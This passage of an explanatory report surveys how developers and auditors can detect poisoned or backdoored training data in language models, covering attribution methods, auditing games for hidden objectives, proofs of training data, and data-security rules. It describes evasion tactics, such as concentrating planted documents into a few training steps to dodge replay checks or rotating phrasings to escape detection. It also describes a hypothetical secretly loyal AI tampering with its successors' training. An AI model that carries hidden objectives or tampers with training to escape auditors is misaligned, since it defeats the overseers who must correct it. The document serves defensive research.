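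Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant manner that almost any example answers would bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced all seven habits except increased refusals, at least to some degree. If they are right, an auditor who searches only the last dataset may miss the responsible text, which could have entered at an earlier stage.

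Planted content from one source should be easier to trace. In a second test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the mix gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. An AI judge that only read the examples caught 97.3% of the bad ones and brought the rate to zero. EK-FAC caught 70.8% and left the rate at 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% from random removal. An auditor who can recognise harmful items by reading them may therefore do better without attribution.

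Attribution is more useful for measuring which bad items matter most. Paulo and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and the model gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. But about 5% of the examples, chosen at random, were enough to produce the full effect, so removing only the highest-scoring items would leave enough others to cause the same harm. The most influential examples also differed between model families, which makes scores from one model less reliable for a model from another family.

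### When nobody has seen the behaviour

All these methods need a behaviour to start from. Some researchers have tested whether an auditor can find one by examining the model alone. In 2025, Marks and colleagues turned this into an auditing game in which red teams trained models with hidden objectives and blue teams, with different levels of access, tried to discover them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools that break a model's representations into more readable features could recover hidden objectives, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never succeeded. In the paper's own experiments, data monitoring was useful where questioning the model was not, though its precision fell as the planted data became more diluted.

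An auditor can narrow the search by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested this on planted examples that make a model insert chosen content whenever it does a certain kind of task, for instance mentioning Guatemala in short verses. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to discover. Their method has five steps:

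1. Give both models the same prompts from 141 candidate tasks, each followed by a continuation that the base model wrote.
2. At every position in the continuation, compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token.
3. Average the differences for each task and shortlist the three tasks with the largest.
4. Collect 90 answers from each model for every shortlisted task.
5. Raise an alarm if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

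The second step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' probabilities and m is their average, the divergence is ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m). It is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when the models have no likely token in common.

Sun and colleagues trained 216 poisoned models, half from Llama and half from Qwen. Most were trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 planted ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the misses were weak attacks. Only 53 of the Llama models gave the planted content in at least 60% of relevant answers, and the method identified the right task for 45 of those. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning had made that model keep writing "make sure". Without the shortlist, the method would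 have checked all 141 tasks and wrongly flagged 21 of the 30.

These results depend on conditions that Sun and colleagues set out:

- The auditor must be able to query the base model as well as the fine-tuned one, and see the probabilities of at least the five likeliest tokens.
- The affected task must be among the candidates. When the team took it off the list, the method declared 100 of the 108 Llama models clean.
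- The planted content must recur in the same words. An attack that rotated among five names for the same thing escaped detection and still worked.

The shortlist also became less reliable when the ordinary training data covered more of the candidate tasks. With 20 such tasks, the method identified the right task for 8 of 12 models, but with 40 or 100 it did so for at most 2. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought this back to 8, but generating the answers took more than three times as much compute.

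*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, also compares two versions of a model. The researchers grouped ordinary user prompts by how Olmo 2's answers had changed during preference training, and matched the groups to training items. Some groups consisted of harmful requests that the model had begun to comply with. The researchers had already found a more specific form of this behaviour, and they do not claim that the grouping alone would have led them to it.

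### Can a model audit replace a data audit?

There is a reasonable case that auditing a model can replace auditing its training data. People use the model and never touch the data, so planted items that don't affect the model do them no harm. A model audit also covers tampering that a check of stored data would miss, such as an altered data loader. And many organisations that deploy a model have no access to its training data.

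An auditor who questions the model may never hit on a backdoor's trigger. Comparing the model with its base model removes the need to guess the trigger, but the auditor still needs a list of tasks that includes the right one. The base model also has to be trustworthy, because if somebody planted the content during pretraining, both versions may behave the same way and the comparison would show nothing. Reading the model's internal workings doesn't necessarily help. Sun and colleagues shortlisted the right task for 73 Llama models when they compared output probabilities, but for only 25 to 29 when they compared internal representations without clean fine-tuned models for reference.

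A model audit is also valid only for the version the auditor tested, because later training can strengthen a backdoor, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

Banerjee and Aarne consider both kinds of audit underdeveloped. They add a further layer, AI control, because they assume no audit will give certainty. AI control means monitoring a deployed model in real time and blocking malicious actions. Monitoring may also catch the first example of a behaviour, which the reverse search can start from. A model audit can provide a starting point too. If it finds that "Guatemala" keeps appearing in verses, someone can find most of the responsible examples with a text search, provided they have the training data and not just evidence of the pattern.

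### What retained data allows after a discovery

The most complete investigation of this kind traced a behaviour that nobody seems to have planted. Goodfire's researchers noticed that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model began to obey some harmful requests after preference training, but only if the request contained a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The Allen Institute had published the training data and the model from just before that stage, so outsiders could trace the cause.

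They averaged the differences between the model's representations of its old and new answers to 150 such requests. They then did the same subtraction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, taking the preferred answer minus the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the first result. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer obeyed a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. The researchers tried three remedies, each followed by retraining from the earlier model:

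| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap which answer is preferred | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge, both of which achieved smaller reductions when the same number of pairs was removed. Removing whole sources worked best, but it may have discarded far more than 30,000 pairs and was possible only because the dataset recorded which model had written each answer.

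Records of this kind can identify a supplier even when the scores for single items are unreliable. Suppose a vendor provided 2% of a dataset. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring items, about 20 should be the vendor's, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 60 would be very unlikely by chance. But an innocent vendor might have supplied most of the data on the subject those items cover, so the auditor should compare the vendor's items with others on the same subject. If suspicion remains, the developer can pull everything from that vendor, including items with low scores, and use worker codes to see whether one account wrote them. None of this establishes intent, since harmful data can also be produced without it, as presumably happened when four models wrote Olmo's worst preference data.

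How much training the developer must repeat to repair the model depends on the stage at which the malicious content entered. If it entered in post-training, the developer can return to a copy of the model saved before the affected stage. If it entered in pretraining, the developer usually has no useful copy to return to. When 250 documents are scattered at random through a pretraining run, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so the developer would have to repeat almost all the training.

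Unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to undo the effect of particular items, takes less computation than retraining. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method that uses influence scores to shortlist suspicious examples, checks their meaning, and then trains the model in the reverse direction on the confirmed ones. Its experiments used summarisation models with about 400 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a large chatbot. Whichever remedy the developer chooses, retesting the original trigger can show only that this behaviour has gone, and a second backdoor from the same attacker could remain.

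All of this requires the developer to have kept the data itself, along with tamper-proof logs of who supplied it and which version went into training. The text of Olmo's pretraining mix would take up roughly 25 terabytes, so storing it costs little compared with training. Hashes alone are not enough. Nautiyal's training logs contained hashes of the model's attempts instead of their text, so to examine individual attempts, he had to generate new ones from a saved copy of the model.

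## Proving which data a model was trained on

A developer can keep a clean dataset on file, with a signed hash for every document, and still train the model on different data. An insider might alter the data loader, or a company might show a regulator one dataset and train on another. The hashes would still match, because they are computed from the stored files, not from the data used in training.

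Somebody therefore has to connect the dataset to the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a procedure between a prover, who trained the model, and a verifier, who checks the claim. The prover hands over a dataset, the finished parameters and evidence about the run. The procedure is valid if it meets two conditions:

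- If the prover reports the true dataset, the verifier accepts with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the prover reports a different dataset, the verifier rejects with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂, whatever false evidence the prover could feasibly compute.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Checking must also use far less computing power than training. A verifier could in principle repeat every run, but a government that did so would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited.

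A company's training team can also act as the prover and its security staff as the verifier. This arrangement suits the search for planted content because the company itself may be the victim.

Proof of training data grew out of proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. In proof of learning, the owner shows a record of the training run, which a thief must not be able to fake using less computing power than the original training took. A proof of training data must also defeat a developer who is willing to use more.

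### Checkpoints, replay and memorisation

Choi and colleagues do not claim to meet their own definition. They offer tests that make it difficult to lie about training data. They tried these mainly on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

The prover first hands over a transcript of the run: the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters at one moment, which developers save anyway in case a run crashes. The GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps, each adjusting the parameters once, and checkpoints every 1,000 steps divided it into 18 segments. The verifier measures how far the parameters moved in each segment and looks for odd jumps.

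For a suspicious segment, the verifier can replay the training. Starting from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, they train on the data that the prover claims to have used and compare their result, Ŵᵢ, with the prover's next checkpoint, Wᵢ. The error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

If both versions moved a distance of 10 and ended up 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The error is rarely zero even for an honest prover, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. Replay is the most reliable of the tests, but replaying a segment takes as much computation as the original training did, so a verifier can replay only a few segments.

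The memorisation test is cheap enough to use on every segment. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d),

where loss is the model's prediction error and held-out text is text that the prover kept out of training. They then look at the jump from one checkpoint to the next, M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁). Suppose the held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15 during a segment, while the loss on one document falls from 3.18 to 3.00. M rises from 0.02 to 0.15, a jump of 0.13. In their experiments, the average M for a segment's documents peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. If a prover invents a checkpoint instead of training, the peak is missing. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to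 the 1 billion parameters they tested, but weaker near the end of training.

The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover skipped. The verifier finds the cut-off that the jumps of 10% of held-out documents fall below. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of their jumps should fall below it too. If only 3% of all the declared documents have jumps below the cut-off, the prover can have skipped at most about 30% of them.

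A prover might still look for an innocent dataset that happens to lead to the same final parameters, for instance by arranging its documents in a carefully chosen order. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues let the data determine its own order. The prover computes a seed

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a number the prover picks so that they can repeat a run with a different seed. A public program turns s into both the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one character of one document produces an entirely different order, which would no longer fit the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints. The verifier can recompute the seed from the document hashes alone. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until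 the model produces it.

When run on 1% of the documents in each segment, the new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training. This excludes replay, which uses additional compute for each segment the verifier chooses.

### Undeclared data in small amounts

These tests are better at detecting data that the prover claimed to use but skipped than data that it used but concealed. Content planted during training is concealed data, and the memorisation test can't find it because the verifier doesn't have the documents to test.

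Replay can find added data if the verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues added program code to one segment of the GPT-2 run, amounting to 5% of that segment's data. The parameters moved noticeably further than usual in that segment, and a replay confirmed the mismatch. But 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents that created a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Choi and colleagues say that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few items, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method can also miss a small direct edit to the parameters.

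### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close that gap by recording every update of the parameters instead of one checkpoint per thousand. A recording program runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machines and goes through five steps for each update:

1. It records a fingerprint of the parameters, a fingerprint of the optimiser's state (the running totals that the training program uses to decide how far to move each parameter), and a hash of the batch of data.
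2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and the new state.
3. It derives a random-looking number from the records so far and a secret key. This number decides whether to check the update.
4. If so, it restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared program and data, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then replaces the signing key.

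The trainer has to commit to the result of an update before learning whether the program will replay it. Because each record contains a hash of the one before, nobody can remove or alter a record without breaking the chain. A verifier checks the chain, computes the fingerprint of the finished model and looks for it among the records.

Hashing billions of parameters at every update would be slow, so the program multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed random table with far fewer columns and hashes the smaller product. Liu and Sharma prove that an edit must alter more parameters in each affected row than the product has columns to leave the product unchanged. Editing only a handful of parameters would therefore change the hash.

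The records also let a verifier check whether the model trained on a particular text. For each batch, the program stores a short hash of every fixed-length run of tokens. A verifier who has a document computes the same hashes and searches the records for them. A match shows that the text was in a recorded batch. If there is no match, the text was not in any recorded batch, but concluding that the model never trained on it is only as reliable as the checks for unrecorded data. The search also misses paraphrases.

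Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Replaying 1% of updates almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. However, Liu and Sharma spread that data evenly over the training run, which is the easiest case for random checks.

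The verifier has to trust the recording program, even though it runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make it hard to alter the program or extract the keys. They call this protection an engineering assumption and did not commission a full security audit. They gave an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the scrambled code, but it would be slower.

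The guarantee also requires that each run get only one registered attempt and that the verifier count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer could restart until no replay hit the concealed data. The verifier needs the starting parameters too. If the run starts from an existing model, the verifier cannot tell from the records what that model learned earlier.

### How likely a replay is to hit

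Suppose undeclared data affects k steps of a run, and the verifier replays each step with probability q. If a replay always exposes the data, the verifier misses it only when none of the k steps comes up, so the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Steps with undeclared data | Detection when replaying 1% of steps | Detection when replaying 10% | Share of steps to replay for a 95% chance |
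|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | 1.2% |

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. Reading a random sample becomes ineffective as a web corpus grows, but replaying 1% of training steps is just as likely to detect undeclared data that was used in 250 steps of a long run as in 250 steps of a short one. Replaying 1% of a longer run takes more compute.

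If somebody scattered 250 undeclared documents at random over the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run, the documents would land in about 248 different steps, and replaying 1% of the steps would catch at least one of them about nine times out of ten. An attacker who knew about the replays would use fewer steps. Each step processed 491,520 tokens, so all 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, would fit into a single step, and the chance of detection would drop to 1%.

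Souly and colleagues found that planted items work less well when they make up a large part of a batch, so an attacker who packs the documents together to hide them from replay loses some of their effect. This protection may be weak, because the attacker could spread the same documents over ten steps. They would then make up only 8.5% of each batch, far below the 50% at which Souly and colleagues saw a clear loss, and replaying 1% of the training steps would miss all of them nine times out of ten. Nobody has measured how few steps are enough to create a backdoor.

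*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company used the agreed data. It too concludes that an attacker's best strategy is to tamper with as few parts of the run as possible. The proposed system divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The company sends the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. Afterwards the customer picks blocks, and a protected processor at the company recomputes them.

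This division could help detect concentrated planting. Jin and colleagues advise customers looking for poisoned data to check only the block that receives the data, but at every step. This would leave no unchecked steps where an undeclared batch could be hidden, and the customer would still recompute only part of the model. The system made fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower for language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also produced 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples, which would be hard to sustain in pretraining.

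For post-training, a developer may be able to replay all of the data instead of a sample. Replaying all of Olmo's post-training data would process no more tokens than replaying 1% of its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning would take more compute per token to replay, and the developer would need to have saved the model's own attempts.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The methods above require the verifier to see the data and the model, or to trust a program that does. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement by letting someone prove mathematically that they carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies this to training. The prover commits to a dataset and a model by publishing a short fingerprint of each, then proves that correct training on that dataset produced that model.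 The verifier learns nothing else about either.

To build such a proof, the prover writes each training step as a very large set of equations and shows that they know numbers that satisfy all of them. Most of the equations are long sums, because a model mostly multiplies tables of numbers. A technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round, the checker supplies a random number and the prover must give a consistent answer. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false claim will almost certainly fail at least one check.

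Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small additional matrices, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps on the largest of these models would take one graphics processor nearly three days. Training chips are built for fast, approximate 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers of up to 256 bits and must account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on a single processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

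A proof can also cover rules about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system in which the proof fails if the prover swaps in an example from outside the permitted collection, skips an update or changes the settings. The examples stay hidden. A proof of every step would expose even a single undeclared batch, which a random replay could miss.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how a finished model performs on text that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the model. This takes less computation than proving each training step, as some systems with similar names do. The prototype took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations. The result does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so it cannot rule out undeclared data. An auditor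 who already has a planted document could use the system to check whether the model predicts that document suspiciously well.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that proofs could reach the largest models if developers proved only parts of the training run. In their design, the developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results during training, and devices on the cables between machines independently record the traffic. The auditor then picks steps and individual numbers within them for the developer to prove. If 1% of the numbers in a table were wrong, checking 4,605 at random would miss the error with a probability of 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. They estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly because the chips would have to run in a slower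 mode that gives identical results every time.

This is a blueprint, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about three years and require solving thirteen open problems. The blueprint does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent large models do. It would also check only a sample of training steps. The proof for a chosen step would be nearly certain, but a single bad step among thousands would probably not be chosen.

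### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the owner of the machine cannot read or change. The processor can sign a statement of which program ran there and on what input, using a key that the manufacturer built in. If the model is trained inside this area, the statement can serve as a proof of training data.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. Large datasets don't fit into protected memory, so the program has to fetch records from an ordinary disk, where somebody could swap them after they are checked but before they are used. The system therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. It multiplies the hashes together so that the final value doesn't depend on the order of reading. Each hash also covers the record's position number, so exchanging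 two records would change the final value.

The final value depends on every record, so one undeclared document would change it. A verifier who knows the expected value for the approved dataset would notice the change, even if the document affected only a few training steps. The signed statement also identifies the software, so the verifier could detect an altered data loader.

Hashing records from disk adds little training time. It slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter model by 5.6% and the fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters by at most 2.3%. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured these slowdowns against training on the same protected machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from the protection itself. Large pretraining runs use thousands of processors, but the team leaves training across several machines to future work.

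The verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have built the hardware correctly and kept the keys safe. The team also excludes physical tampering and side channels (indirect leaks such as differences in timing). Those exclusions matter most when the suspect owns the data centre, so a developer worried about one dishonest engineer may accept them more readily than a government checking a rival state. For low-trust cases like the latter, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recomputing random samples from committed records on machines cut off from all networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

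The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Largest test | Extra cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and memorisation tests | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any replay | That small additions don't matter |
| Signed record of every update | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine |
| Recomputing blocks on a protected processor | Fine-tuning, 14 billion parameters | 11% to 36% more time for language models | The processor's maker, and the choice of blocks |
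| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | LoRA fine-tuning, 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the step | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Training inside secure hardware | Training, 124 million; fine-tuning, 8 billion | Up to 5.6%, plus the cost of protection | The hardware makers, and no physical tampering |

Nobody has demonstrated any of these on the pretraining of a model as large as Olmo's, let alone on a leading commercial one.

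### When the planted content is in the declared dataset

Suppose an outsider posts 250 documents on the web that are designed to plant a backdoor. A crawler collects them, they pass the filters, and the developer hashes the dataset that contains them and trains a model on it. The developer then produces a valid zero-knowledge proof, or a signed statement from flawless hardware, that the model was trained on this dataset and nothing else. That claim is true even though the model has a backdoor, because the malicious documents were part of the dataset.

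A proof of training data establishes that the declared data and the data used in training are the same. It would expose a company that conceals a dataset, or someone who alters the data after the developer has finalized the list of training data. It would not expose malicious content that web authors, contractors or vendors contribute in the normal way, or a file that an employee changes before the developer finalizes the list, because that material is already part of the declared data. Every method in this section has this limit, and better engineering will not remove it.

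The proof is still useful in these cases because it links an auditor's findings to the data the model learned from. Without it, even a thorough search of a dataset only establishes what is in the files on a disk. The proof doesn't improve the search itself, so a search with a 60% chance of finding a planted document would still have a 60% chance with a perfect proof.

Cryptography can help auditors search a dataset that the developer refuses to show them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that a committed model came from a committed dataset, and auditors can later ask for the result of a computation on them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly propose running a public classifier on random entries of the hidden dataset and proving what share it flags. An auditor could learn, for example, that less than 1% of the entries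 look malicious, but the usual weaknesses of filters and random samples would remain.

A proof of fine-tuning also does not cover how the original model was trained. If someone planted a backdoor during pretraining, a developer who later fine-tunes that model can prove every step of the fine-tuning without revealing the backdoor. The proofs would have to go back to the first step of pretraining, the stage that takes the most computation to prove.

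Once someone discovers a planted document, published records of every training batch would let outsiders find out which models trained on an exact copy, even if developers kept their datasets private.

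## Who must check training data, and what they must show

A government worried about planted content can place three duties on a developer. It can require the developer to describe its training data, for instance by publishing a list of sources. It can require the developer to secure the data against tampering, with access controls and hashes. Or it can require evidence that somebody has searched the data for planted content and that the search works. A developer could meet the first two duties without ever searching for planted content.

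As of December 2026, binding laws in the European Union and California require developers to describe their training data. The detailed guidance on securing that data is voluntary, and little of it calls for evidence that developers have searched their data. China's standard comes closest because it sets fixed sample sizes and pass rates, but it mainly covers illegal content.

### Describing the data

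Every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to publish a summary of the data it used, from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. How much a company must disclose depends on the source:

| Source | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including copies of Common Crawl | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of all the public data of its type), and a general description of the rest |
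| Pages the company crawled itself | The crawler's name, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Private datasets from vendors and other third parties | Names only if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Ratings and examples from people it hired | A description in words |
| Text from other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise information about them |

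A developer that crawled the Pravda network's English-language site and trained on it would almost certainly have to list the domain. The site had about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, where the average host has about 53 in a single crawl, so it would rank in the top tenth. A developer that took the same pages from Common Crawl would only have to name Common Crawl. Vendors can also stay anonymous, even though their workers have some of the most direct access to post-training data.

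The names of text-generating models are more useful to an auditor. If someone later finds a backdoor in one of those models, outsiders can look up which other models were trained on its text. A company that fine-tunes another company's model reports only the data it added, but it must name the original model so that readers can trace where the new one came from. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. They may omit information they can no longer recover if they explain why.

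The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the company trained on any particular content. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission wrote the form mainly for copyright holders, people whose personal data may be in the training set, researchers and business customers, and did not include planted content among its stated reasons for the form.

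California's law is similar but looser. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets for any generative AI system that they released from 2022 onward and offer to Californians. According to the National Law Review, the summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it cleaned or modified them. A developer therefore has to disclose whether it cleaned its data, but not how much bad material the cleaning missed. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism.

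### Securing the data

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for the most advanced models, those that pose what it calls systemic risk. Their developers can comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where "GPAI" means general-purpose AI. They may also show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

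The Code's security measures mostly aim to prevent theft of the model. One appendix lists six objectives for protecting unreleased parameters, with measures such as a register of every copy, strong encryption and restricted access to data centres. Training data appears in a single line of the part on insider threats, where companies commit to "checking training data for indications of tampering". This is the most direct requirement in the European and American texts discussed here. But the line specifies no method, sample size or acceptable error rate, so a company that ran a keyword search could argue that it had complied.

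The same part of the Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control such access. A vendor's raters can change what the model learns, but the checks don't cover them because they normally have no such access. The Code's definition of insiders does include AI models, which is appropriate because models now generate a lot of training data.

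Security agencies have given more practical advice. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is not binding, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that an organisation:

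1. check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and sign it on arrival;
2. store it in a signed database that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones;
3. have whoever revises the data sign the new version;
4. verify the database's certificate at the start of every training run, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

The last step would catch a file that somebody swapped after the checks, which a signature at the time of purchase cannot do alone. Under the guidance, an organisation that lacks the resources to check web-crawled data properly should not use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

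The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" planted examples when there are few of them. Later in 2025, the 250-document experiment showed that dilution does little against a simple backdoor, so a developer who followed this advice could buy more data and gain nothing.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), also voluntary, assumes that developers will probably discover planted data only after training, "if at all". It therefore asks them to record at least the source of public training data, such as the web address, and the date and time they obtained it. These records are inexpensive to keep, and they let a developer check whether the affected pages are in its datasets if somebody reports an attack.

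The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the taxonomy as a reference. The taxonomy gives auditors and developers a common vocabulary but doesn't require anyone to check training data.

### Showing that somebody looked

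The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider demanding that anyone who supplies a dataset or model formally certify that it is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier that has never searched its data can sign in good faith. The certificate would still have some value after an attack becomes public, since a supplier that had heard about the attack could no longer sign in good faith without checking.

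Elsewhere, the agencies write that dataset publishers and model developers should ideally be able to attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. They call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and explain that research is moving too fast to prescribe precise methods. That is a good reason not to require a particular filter but a weaker reason not to require a measurement, because a developer using any filter can report what share of hidden test items it caught.

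The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Force | Describe the data | Secure the data | Show a check for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Binding, with fines | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, security measures | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | Not its purpose | Yes, but mostly the model | A check, with no standard for it |
| California's disclosure law | Binding, no compliance mechanism | Yes | No | No |
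| Guidance from the NSA and partner agencies | Advice | Records of origin | Yes | Certificates, and ideally test results |
| UK Code of Practice | Voluntary | Sources and dates | Yes | Checks on data, with no error rate |

### Tracking the data or only auditing the model

The rules leave developers to decide how much to invest in data and how much in testing the finished model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author describes as rough, compares three levels of protection:

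| Protection | What an attacker still has to do | Suggested share of new research |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data, audits of the model, and controls that stop anyone swapping the model for another | Get planted data past the filters, and the result past auditors who have the data | 40% |
| Audits and controls against swapping, without tracking | Add unrecorded data and get the result past the auditors | 55% |
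| Audits only | Swap the audited model for one that nobody has audited | 5% |

The author suspects that leading AI companies currently have only the lowest level, but offers no evidence. If so, an attacker inside such a company has little reason to plant data, because replacing the model would be easier. Better research on data poisoning wouldn't help, which is why that case gets only 5%.

The note considers a future in which AI systems do most AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors, so one successful attack might spread to every later model. Tracking makes such an attack harder because it stops anyone from adding data without leaving a record. The company can filter the recorded data before training, or keep it for the people who audit the finished model. Without a record, auditors may have to find a behaviour that depends on a password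 they have never seen. Forethought therefore expects audits without tracking to fail eventually and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

Most research nevertheless goes to protection without tracking. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't have finished building their tracking systems, which makes the danger greater. If it takes longer, the author thinks companies will more likely than not track everything, partly because capable AI could speed up the engineering. That may be too optimistic, because AI can't recreate records that nobody kept, and companies often build new models on old ones. The author also recognises that companies may have to start tracking well before the danger is real if research shows it to be essential.

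To find out what works, Forethought proposes contests between a team that plants data and a team that tries to detect it:

1. The defenders set up the best current filters and model audits, then stop changing them.
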